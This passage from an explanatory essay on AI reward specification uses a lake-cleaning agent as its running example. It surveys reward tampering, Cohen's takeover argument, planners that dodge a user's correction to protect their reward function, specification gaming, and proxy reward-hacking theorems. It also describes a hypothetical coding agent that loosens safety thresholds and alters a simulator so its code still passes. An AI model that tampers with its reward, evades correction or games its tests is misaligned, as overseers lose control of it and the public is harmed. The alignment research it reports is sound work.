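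The last two assumptions concern power. One is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Cohen makes an exception for an agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest if winning is possible. The interviewers objected that other AI systems of similar ability might restrain such an agent. Cohen thinks those systems would have the same incentive, so the agent could offer to secure their rewards as well.

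In his essay, Cohen quantifies these doubts for very advanced agents whose builders make no effort to avoid the problem. He gives a 40 per cent chance that the assumption about rational planning fails for at least 40 per cent of these agents, and a 10 per cent chance that the argument applies to none of them, because each violates at least one assumption. These figures are his own guesses, chosen to be generous to optimists.

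The lake authority could have a problem even if not all six assumptions hold. The last two are needed to conclude that the agent takes control of the world, but an agent with a boat could tamper with its reward just by moving a buoy. Cohen argues, however, that an agent too weak to resist would gain little from obvious tampering, because people would notice and switch it off. Finding out how often trained models actually tamper requires experiments on what training produces.

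### Scoring the agent's picture of the world

One remedy is to score what the agent believes about the world instead of what it sees. Daniel Dewey took a step in this direction in 2011 by applying a utility function to the agent's entire record of observations and actions. If the system moves the buoys into a clean inlet, the record includes the move. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that such a function can prevent tampering by rewarding only one reliable course of action, but someone would again have to know that course in advance.

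In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard made a more practical proposal, in which the agent builds a model of the environment from its observations and the utility function scores the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from that belief. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him if he knew they were ill. Similarly, if a system moved the buoys, the lake would still be dirty in its model, so its score would stay low.

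Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent can also stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the reward is the number of diamonds in view, the best strategy is to cover the lens with pictures and look at the goal area. However, a model trained to predict later observations can predict better by tracking where the real diamonds are, because the lens may become clear again. A reward based on the diamonds' positions in such a model can encourage the agent to move the real diamonds.

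This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. If no instrument ever detects dead fish, the model can predict the observations without representing them. Hibbard accepts that the method relies on prior assumptions about the environment and on an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than tampering, such as misjudging what its actions will do.

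Cohen considers the remedy unworkable in general because he thinks it requires designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand. Everitt and colleagues' approach requires less, since the agent can learn its model as long as the reward function can read it. But Cohen's objection applies if the agent must also learn the reward function from reward signals, because those signals come from a physical device and the agent could again adopt the proximal hypothesis.

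### Why a planner might leave its reward function alone

Moving the buoys changes the *input* to the reward function. A system could also edit the program that computes the reward, and this calls for a different remedy. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, suggested that the agent should evaluate each imagined future with the reward function it has now.

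Suppose the lake system plans for twelve months. Its present function gives 1 for each month in which the lake is clean, and cleaning takes four months. Rewriting the function takes one month, after which every month earns 100, whatever the water is like. The system compares three plans:

| Plan | Reward it would receive | Score by its present function |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the lake | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the function, then do nothing | 1,100 | 0 |
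| Rewrite the function, then clean the lake | 1,100 | 7 |

An ordinary reward maximiser adds up the rewards it will receive, each computed by the function in place at that time. It therefore uses the middle column and rewrites the function. Schmidhuber's planner uses the last column. It predicts the state of the lake under each plan and scores every month with its present function. The new function's 100s never enter the sum, so rewriting gains nothing and wastes a month. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the objective changes from ΣR(Sₜ; Θₜ) to ΣR(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Θₜ is the function's settings at time t and k is the present.

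The table leaves out that, after a rewrite, the system would choose its later actions by the new function, so it wouldn't carry out the third plan. A planner that foresees this has a reason to protect its present function from the authority as well as from accidents. In another version of the grid, the function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake, and a user corrects it if the agent walks past them. A planner that takes its future choices into account walks around the user to avoid the correction, and collects rocks.

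Everitt and colleagues also describe a planner that chooses each action as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions, even though that function may change. The planner has no reason to protect the function or to change it, so it walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But it can act inconsistently. If the correction comes late, it may carry rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them.

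The result holds only if the function scores states of the world rather than its own future settings, and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition would fail if, for example, a neighbouring authority could read the function, because the system might then gain by changing it to look like a more reliable partner. Everitt and colleagues also stress that preventing tampering doesn't make the function a good one. The planner that protects its liking for rocks just keeps the reward function it started with.

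A further approach treats rewards as evidence about what people want. In Everitt and Hutter's 2016 proposal, the agent uses the reward signal to learn a utility function, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to corrupt the signal. The designer can state the constraint in terms of the agent's beliefs, without listing every kind of tampering. Such learners benefit from better evidence. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might interrogate its user by force to get it. When an agent tries to infer the intended function directly, someone also has to specify how the evidence relates to what people want. The agent can't learn that relation from data, because it never observes the intended function.

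### Naming things in a model nobody wrote

Scoring beliefs also requires someone to find which parts of the agent's model represent the relevant beliefs. A trained system's model of the lake may consist of thousands of unlabelled numbers. In a minimal example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. An agent may have no incentive to change its own model, but ordinary further training changes it anyway.

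Peter de Blanc called the more general problem an *ontological crisis* in a 2011 paper. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model contains. If an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its goal may refer to something the new one lacks. Suppose the lake system's first model has a single quantity for algae, and its reward function penalises that quantity. With more data, the model tracks forty species separately, some of them toxic and others the main food of young fish. The officials meant to penalise the toxic ones, but "algae" in the old model covered all forty, and a system that carried the penalty over to all of them would starve the fish.

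De Blanc explored an automatic way to translate utilities from an old model to a new one. The method compares how actions lead from one state to another in each model, finds the mapping that best preserves these patterns, and uses it to carry the utilities across. This is sensible when the new model is a finer version of the old. It helps less in the case of the algae, because nothing in the old model's behaviour shows which species the officials meant.

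The *diamond maximiser*, a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets aside the difficulty of specifying human values. The task is to describe a program that would fill the world with as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. Diamond has a clear physical definition, in which each carbon atom bonds to four others. But the program has to learn physics for itself, and it may arrive at a theory in which atoms are not basic objects. Someone then has to specify which patterns in that theory count as carbon. If this is hard for diamond, it is presumably harder for a goal such as "the residents still decide".

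In the discussion under Turner's essay, one commenter argued that learned concepts might be good enough. A diamond maximiser might recognise only diamonds with a typical diamond shape, and so never build planets of pure carbon, but it would still make a great many diamonds. Turner doubted that a learned concept would have a clean enough boundary. Errors in the boundary matter most when a system searches for the highest-scoring states, because those may be the states that the concept misclassifies.

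Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes this task as pointing an agent at a hidden cause of what it senses. A person wants an apricot on a plate and presses a reward button when they see one. At first, the agent's abilities are so limited that it can get the button pressed only by providing a real apricot. Later it can make a convincing fake, press the button itself or alter the signal. The aim is a training method that identifies the apricot as the goal in the first stage, so that the agent uses its new abilities to provide real apricots in the second. An easier approach would train the agent not to interfere with the button. In a comment on the page, Yudkowsky says he would have less confidence in that approach if somebody else started interfering, since the agent might have learned only not to interfere itself.

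The apricot at least exists in everyone's model of the world. John Wentworth, who named the *pointers problem* in 2020, argued that people's values concern things in their own models, and that these things may have no exact counterpart in the AI's model or in reality. A resident may want the lake back in its "natural balance", but an ecologist's model might contain no such balance, only species whose numbers have always risen and fallen. The resident does want something, and with better information might be able to say what, but searching the AI's beliefs will not find natural balance. Defining an idealised reward would require deciding what the resident should want instead.

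Experiments have made progress on the easier case, where a model does contain the concept. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared ways of detecting and controlling concepts in two language models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For detection, simple methods worked best, such as taking the difference between a model's average internal activity on text that contains the concept and on text that doesn't. *Sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to split a model's activity into separate meaningful features without labels, were not competitive. For control, writing an instruction in the prompt beat every method that changed the model's internal activity.

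Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activity that tracks a concept if they have labelled examples. The lake authority would also need the direction to do three things that detecting a concept in ordinary text doesn't test: pick out living fish in situations where nobody can supply labels, keep doing so after the model is retrained, and remain accurate while a planner searches for states that raise the score.

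## Whether the best-scoring outcome is the intended one

An idealised reward based on the whole history of the lake meets the third condition by definition, because it gives its highest score to the history its author would like best. The rewards people can write fall short of this ideal, even when they refer to the world rather than the buoys. How close must such a reward be to the ideal for an optimiser to safely aim for its highest score?

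### What it means for a maximum to be safe

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a test for whether the best-scoring outcome is the intended one. He stated it for a *loss function*, a penalty for error that training is meant to lower, which works like a reward with its sign reversed. According to *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, he calls a loss function *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that achieves the lowest possible loss is aligned with our goals.

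The word "every" makes the test demanding. If the authority rewards only a clean lake on the last day, a system that rebuilds the sewage works and one that poisons the algae and evicts the farmers may tie for the best possible score, so the reward fails the test. Real training never reaches the optimum, but the test is still useful because better optimisation brings systems closer to that optimum.

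One objection is that almost no loss could meet the definition. Suppose a loss depends only on a model's answers. A model could break into the computer's operating system before it starts work, then give the same answers as an optimal model. It would have the same loss, so it would also be optimal, but it would not be aligned. In the discussion *Is "outer alignment" meant to be applicable in the general case?*, Hubinger says he would count every channel through which a model receives or sends anything as an input or output. The break-in is then one of the model's outputs, and the loss can penalise it. This saves the definition, but the loss now has to score everything the model does to the world, which is much harder than marking its answers.

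For some reward functions, the best-scoring outcome may still be the intended one. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* argues that a model which answers every scientific question correctly has no room to pursue anything else, because changing an answer would make it wrong. The essay allows for an exception when a prediction affects what it predicts. Suppose the lake system only forecasts water quality, and officials act on its forecasts. It might get its lowest loss from forecasts that lead them to kill the lake, because a dead lake is easier to predict than a living one.

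Optimal performance is also hard to define because it depends on which cases count. In chess, a program can check who won any game. For a model trained on a large amount of internet text, the essay's preferred definition involves all the ways history could have gone after some past date, weighted by quantum mechanics. Its author calls this definition contrived.

### One wrong state is enough

A reward can be accurate on average and still give its highest score to a terrible outcome. Suppose a score is right about 999,999 of a million possible plans for the lake, but ranks the remaining plan, which is disastrous, above all the others. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never pick that one, but a system that compares all million plans and takes the highest-scoring one will always choose it.

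*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and they crash if both turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
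| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent's values are correct for three of the four settings. Choosing a setting at random would cause a crash a quarter of the time, but an agent that maximises these values always causes one.

Cross and colleagues then ask how rare errors must be to rule this out. They give each of N states a value between 0 and 1 and let the agent's values differ from people's on at most a fraction β of the states. They call the agent's values *catastrophic* if, for every kind of optimiser, increasing power drives the expected value to people to its minimum. If people consider no state perfect, catastrophic values are possible whenever β is at least 1/N, which is enough to allow a single error.

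If people give m states the perfect score of 1, and their values take at least three levels, the condition becomes

β ≥ (m + 1)/N

No state can score higher than a perfect one, so the worst state can rank first only if the agent's values are wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. If the lake has a thousand possible conditions and 50 of them are perfect, that takes 51 errors, or 5.1 per cent. A reward can contain more errors without ranking the worst state first if its author would be completely happy with many different conditions of the lake.

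These results show that catastrophic values could pass a given check, but not how likely training is to produce them. Scattered errors would seldom rank the worst state highest. But designers mostly check ordinary states, so errors about extreme states are the most likely to go unnoticed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable maximiser would need an astronomical number of bits of information about what people want.

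The best-known historical example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on the game, which awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. They had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

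The boat really hit the targets, so the agent did not falsify any sensor reading. This is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well in a way the author did not intend, without tampering with the scoring mechanism. People who were trying to win the race earned points as they progressed, so ordinary play gave little hint that the highest scores came from doing something else. Trial and error in a video game was enough to find those scores, without a powerful optimiser.

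### Leaving something out

Errors in a reward are often systematic, because people reward what they can easily measure and leave out the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) identifies when such omissions are certain to lead to a bad outcome.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people's true utility U rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The system changes the world gradually, staying within these limits, and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go.

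If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable.

Suppose the officials care about the clarity of the water and the farmers' yearly balance, but reward only clarity. Both use the same land, labour and money, so the two levels can add up to at most 20. An attribute at level s is worth

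100 − 100 × 2^(−s/10)

and true utility is the sum of the two values. Each extra unit is therefore worth less than the one before, and losses hurt more as they grow. At first the water is murky, the farmers break even and all 20 units of resources lie idle.

| Clarity | Farmers' balance | Value of clarity | Value of balance | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
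| 30 | −10 | 87.5 | −100 | −12.5 |
| 40 | −20 | 93.8 | −300 | −206.2 |
| 50 | −30 | 96.9 | −700 | −603.1 |

The system first uses the idle resources, which helps the lake and harms nobody. After that, it can make the water clearer only by taking resources from the farms. The reward still rises at every step, but true utility then falls sharply. How far it falls depends on the floor. If the banks won't let the farmers go into debt, the system has to stop at a true utility of 75, which is much better than where it started. If the farmers can go 30 units into debt, it ends at −603.

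Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. Choose any level of utility, however low. Optimising any proxy that leaves out an attribute will eventually push true utility down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

- For every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
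- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The result holds whichever optimisation method the system uses. A guarantee this general also requires the compactness condition, because without it some proxy can rise as far as possible while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Diminishing returns can be enough to produce compactness. If utility and resource use are each sums over the attributes, compactness follows when, as an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero without ever rising, and the resources needed for each further unit of the attribute do not approach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the designer rewards, the system eventually does more harm than good.

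Real quantities usually have floors, so "without bound" is best read as "as bad as the floor allows", which could be very bad for a lake or a valley. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only proxies that omit an attribute entirely. Cross and colleagues report that the philosopher Neth made this criticism in 2026, pointing out that a proxy might depend on every attribute but in too simple a way. Cross and colleagues found a condition under which some of these proxies are catastrophic too.

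### Holding the rest still, or changing the reward

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to make the system keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any increase in the proxy then increases true utility too, provided the proxy values the rewarded attributes correctly given the current state of the others. At the lake, clarity would rise to 20 while the farmers' balance stayed at 0, for a true utility of 75. The best state, with clarity and balance both at 10, has a utility of 100. The instructions would also have to refer to the full state to specify what the system must leave unchanged. This is hard to do reliably because, as they accept, people care about a presumably large and unknown set of attributes.

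The other remedy is to keep updating the reward. At regular intervals, a person looks at the world and either sends the system a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, since the system might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the rewarded ones. Under that assumption, the person should reward whichever attributes currently give the most utility per unit of resources.

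When clarity is at 20 and the farmers' balance is at 0, an extra unit of balance is worth four times as much as one of clarity. The officials switch the reward to the farmers' balance, and the system moves resources back to the farms. If the officials check often enough, they can stop the system when both levels reach 10. With more attributes, this method can stop making progress before it reaches the best state. In the model, the officials can reach the best state by combining the remedies, rewarding the most and least valuable attributes at each stage and holding the others fixed.

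The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop them from changing its reward. Wiener's warning was about machines that don't meet these conditions. The officials also have to know what every attribute is currently worth, including those they left out of the reward because they were hard to measure.

### When a higher score means a worse result

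A designer might settle for a proxy whose improvement never makes things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. For a policy π, let T(π) be its expected return under the true reward and P(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π)

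If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Whether one does exist depends on the environment and on which policies are under consideration.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot can't choose at random which rooms to clean. If it can, this proxy is hackable too, because it can score a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1 to the owner, while tossing a coin and cleaning only the attic on heads, and nothing on tails, scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner.

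Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every finite environment. Over the set of all *stochastic* policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same return. A policy's return weights rewards by how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and policies further along that direction have higher returns. If two rewards have different directions, some small change to a policy raises its return under one and lowers it under the other. Such a change is always available because stochastic policies can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't prevent this, because small changes remain possible.

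A finite set of policies leaves gaps between them, so the small steps may no longer be available. Skalse and colleagues showed that with a finite set, any true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but does not rank the policies identically. The result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. It also extends the idea to an agent's model of the world, which may rank two policies in the wrong order even if the reward is correct. Finite sets of policies offer no similar guarantee for such models.

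A guarantee against reward hacking can be possible if it covers only a few policies. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) produces a proxy reward that is unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that scores best on the proxy. If the second policy scores higher on the proxy than the reference policy, it does at least as well on the true reward. This helps in deciding whether to replace the reference policy, but the guarantee doesn't extend to any third policy.

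Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is "arguably too strict", because it counts even slight reversals in how the proxy and true rewards rank policies, no matter how unlikely training is to find those policies. A dishwashing robot's reward is technically hackable if it gives a low score to a policy that would solve climate change, though this is not a practical concern. They also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

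Knowing whether a proxy is hackable also doesn't tell us what its best-scoring outcome looks like. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, while the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth more. But if the robot can clean all three rooms, both rewards are highest when it does. Under the unhackable proxy that ignored the kitchen, a robot can leave the kitchen dirty and still get the highest score. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every imperfect proxy has a bad maximum, but it does mean that the lake's officials can't conclude from a rising score alone that things are getting better.

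### Diamonds and evaluations of diamonds

Alex Turner thinks the search for a reward that is safe to maximise is a mistake. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he considers an agent that wants its plans to score well on some estimate of how many diamonds they will produce. He argues that such an agent cares about evaluations rather than diamonds, and makes diamonds only if that is the best way it can find to get a high evaluation. He compares this to building a superintelligence that cares only about toasters, then arranging the world so that it can get toasters only by making diamonds.

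An agent like this has a reason to look for plans that the evaluation overrates, while its designers try to make sure there are none. Turner is 95 per cent confident that such plans will always exist for real tasks, because there are so many possible plans and the agent is so good at searching them. He adds that nobody has found a safe objective even for making diamonds or copying a strawberry.

His alternative is to treat reward as a tool for shaping what a system cares about, so the reward doesn't have to match the intended outcome. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer doesn't want it to lift its paws as often as possible. Suppose a person watches an agent through a window and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin. A convincing fake video could fool that person, so the reward isn't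 safe to maximise. But if training produces an agent that wants gold coins rather than reward, the agent has no reason to fake the video.

Paul Christiano, commenting on a draft, replied that the standard can be lower than Turner suggests. A reward doesn't have to be right about every conceivable plan, as long as it tracks what people want in the situations the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent cannot predict where the two differ. This standard is easier to meet, although a powerful optimiser can reach more situations and predict more of the errors.

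A stronger reply is that Turner's alternative also depends on accurate evaluation. Someone has to decide which behaviour to reward while the agent's values are forming. If that person sometimes mistakes a picture of a diamond for a real one, training may strengthen a desire for pictures. If the agent earns rewards for producing hard, transparent stones, it may come to want those and later fill the world with quartz. It wouldn't try to avoid this outcome, because quartz would satisfy its values. Turner also wrote an imagined conversation with Hubinger about the gold-coin case, and Hubinger called it "a pretty reasonable representation". The imagined Hubinger accepts that a looser definition of outer alignment doesn't require a reward that can't be fooled, but he still expects designers to need further training data to rule out silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

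Turner could reply that judging a system's behaviour early in training is easier than judging every plan a superintelligence might devise, and he does argue that early and middle training matter most. The reward then has to meet a lower standard, but only if the system learns the intended value before it can fool the person who presses the reward button.

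## How much information a safe description needs

The lake officials could repair their reward one fault at a time, adding a term for fish, then one for farm income, then one for the residents' power to change their minds. Whether they would ever finish depends on how much information a safe reward must contain. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy prove a lower limit on that amount, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

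### What counts as a catastrophe

A *consequentialist* reward depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. An outcome can be very detailed, such as everything a system will observe from now on. These rewards are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. In the model, a true reward expresses what the designer wants by giving each outcome a number between −1 and 1, and the agent maximises a proxy for it.

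An agent can do a lot of good even if it falls short of the best possible agent, which is the standard many theories of reward use. To separate disappointing results from disastrous ones, Marklund and colleagues use two baselines, each based on a different kind of ignorance.

An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, if a neural network with random weights controls a humanoid robot, the robot falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. The best average result any such policy achieves is roughly the value of the world if the AI does nothing.

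An *uninformed reward* contains just as little information, but the agent that maximises it knows the environment perfectly. Suppose an untrained network turns camera images into scores, and a superintelligent robot does everything it can to raise them. The robot would rearrange the world into whatever the network scores highest, which probably wouldn't include lakes, farms or people. On average, the resulting world would be worth close to nothing to people.

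A catastrophe is any average result below a threshold set between these two baselines. If the lake is worth 0.6 under its present staff and 0.001 after a random rearrangement, the officials might set the threshold at 0.5. A malicious agent could do worse than the random rearrangement, but few researchers worry mainly about malice.

The second baseline depends on a guess about what an agent with an arbitrary goal would do. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a similar definition, which they used in an early version of the other paper, problematic for this reason. They now compare the world without the agent to a history of the world chosen by the simplest possible rule that ignores what people want. Their main example is the building game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city. A very short program can fill each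 of a billion cells with a random block. This destroys the city, but it is also very unlikely to produce the giant spider-shaped buildings that this designer detests. In a smaller example on a grid, the world without the agent has a return of 7.8 and the unrelated history has a return of 0, so an agent with a return of 3.9 has lost half the difference between them.

The change of definition matters little for the theorem below, which assumes that each outcome's true reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Any outcome chosen without regard to people's wishes therefore has the same expected true reward.

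### The lower limit

Suppose a perfect optimiser of the proxy does at least as well, on average, as the threshold v. Theorem 1 says that the proxy must then contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/a) × D(v ‖ b)

Here b is the base rate, which is the average worth of what an agent achieves by maximising an uninformed reward, plus half the standard deviation. D is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In this case the distributions are two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and b:

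D(v ‖ b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a base rate of 0.001, this comes to about 4 bits. If one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, about ten yes-or-no questions, or 10 bits, are enough to pick one out. The figure here is lower because succeeding only half the time takes less information.

The other factor, a, is *attainability*. For a given outcome, this is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over all the environments the designer thinks possible. The theorem uses the outcome with the highest chance. When even that chance is small, the limit becomes very large:

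| Attainability | Least information needed |
|---|---|
| Certain | 4 bits |
| One in a million | 4 million bits, or half a megabyte |
| One in a trillion | 4 trillion bits, or half a terabyte |

Half a megabyte is about the length of a novel in plain text, and half a terabyte is about a million novels.

Marklund and colleagues explain the multiplication with a simplified case. They sort all outcomes at random into a million groups and suppose that only one group will be reachable. The designer must write the reward without knowing which one. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in whichever group it faces, so that outcome must be acceptable in most of the groups, or at least in half of them. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the designer needs about 4 bits for each.

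For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, the theorem counts only the bits needed to find *some* acceptable outcome, not those needed to describe it in full. That number reaches terabytes only if acceptable outcomes are as rare as meaningful files among random strings, in which case most of the bits would be needed to separate meaningful records from noise.

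The limit is also only a minimum, so exceeding it doesn't guarantee safety. A reward could contain a terabyte of accurate information about how residents feel about fish and still lead to a disaster unrelated to fish.

### A reward written once, for a perfect optimiser

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that outcomes are independent of one another. Under this assumption, the agent could learn that a lake with a thousand dead fish is bad and still know nothing about a lake with a thousand and one. The theorem also assumes that which outcomes are reachable has nothing to do with what people want. That is questionable for a lake that people have spent decades trying to improve, though less so when the agent could remake the whole valley.

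The large requirement also assumes that the reward stays fixed. In the simplified case, if the officials could wait until the agent had found out which group of outcomes was reachable, they would only have to tell it which outcome they preferred in that group, instead of in each of a million groups. The requirement would fall from 4 million bits to 4. Marklund and colleagues recommend continued feedback for this reason, although they leave open when it would be enough. Like the regular updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed, continued feedback requires that the officials have time to react and that the agent lets them.

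Fixing faults after they appear is also a form of feedback, but it can come too late. Marklund and colleagues imagine a company whose coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The company can forbid both changes once it discovers them, but by then it may have had a catastrophic blackout.

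Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment completely and always finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed settings. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a system is safe, and Marklund and colleagues identify this as a question for further work.

### When similar outcomes have similar values

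In Theorem 2, the agent can generalise. Outcomes fall into classes, which the agent knows in advance. All outcomes in a class have the same true reward, and the rewards of different classes are independent. The limit has the same form as before, except that a is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a class.

Marklund and colleagues expect this to make little difference, though it could make a great one. They assume that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, and consider the extreme case where either every outcome in a class is reachable or none is. In that case, a broad class is no easier to reach than any single member, so a million-fold multiplier is unchanged.

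That assumption is hard to accept for broad classes. Many futures have a clean lake, and an obstacle to one, such as a shortage of reeds, may not affect another. Suppose a class contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. The chance that at least one is reachable is then above 99.99 per cent, so the multiplier shrinks to almost 1 and the limit falls back to about 4 bits.

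People are alive and to some extent free today, so a capable agent could presumably reach some future in the class "people are alive and free" in nearly every environment a designer would consider. If so, the theorem no longer shows that a safe description has to be long. The same is true if *any* class is reliably reachable, even a terrible one such as "everyone is dead", because a is the highest chance among all the classes.

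Even so, 4 bits may not be enough. If the agent has a list of a thousand classes, a designer can name one with about ten bits, but the list has to be right. A class might include a future in which everyone in the valley is alive, legally free and addicted to something the agent supplies. If that future is worth far less than others in the class, the class has to be split. Narrower classes are harder to reach, which brings back some of the multiplier. Most of the information a designer needs may therefore be in the list, which Theorem 2 assumes the agent already has.

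### What a small amount of pressure can do

The third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that doesn't optimise fully. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies, all equally likely, and shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores. It chooses a distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is the starting distribution and λ (lambda) is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e raised to the power of λ times its expected proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

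No matter how few bits about the true reward a designer can convey, some proxy that uses no more than that many bits, with some positive λ, will let the agent do better than doing nothing useful. This requires only that some of the starting policies have a chance of really being better than others.

Suppose the lake system begins with two harmless pump schedules, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. A poor proxy scores the better schedule one point higher 60 per cent of the time, and one point lower otherwise. With λ at 0.1, the system picks the schedule with the higher score with a probability of 52.5 per cent. This raises the lake's average worth from 0.5 to 0.501, and the theorem guarantees no more than a tiny gain like this. More pressure would also be safe here because both schedules are harmless, but with millions of policies, some of them disastrous, more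 pressure moves the system towards whichever policy the proxy overrates most.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right λ. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation. The same uncertainty would make it hard to set that limit.

### The claim that values are complex

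The idea that specifying a safe goal takes a lot of information is much older than these theorems. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an *Outcome Pump*, a device that resets time until a specified result happens. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so you select her body from a photograph and set the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The device satisfies this request when the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

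"Get my mother out" of a burning building seems a much safer request than it is, because a rescuer would never consider blowing up the building. If you forbid explosions, she might still fall from a second-floor window and break her neck. You would also care about burns, terror, the family dog, and whether she can still see her friends. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He allows that a finite message could describe every judgement you would make, but doesn't think it would be short.

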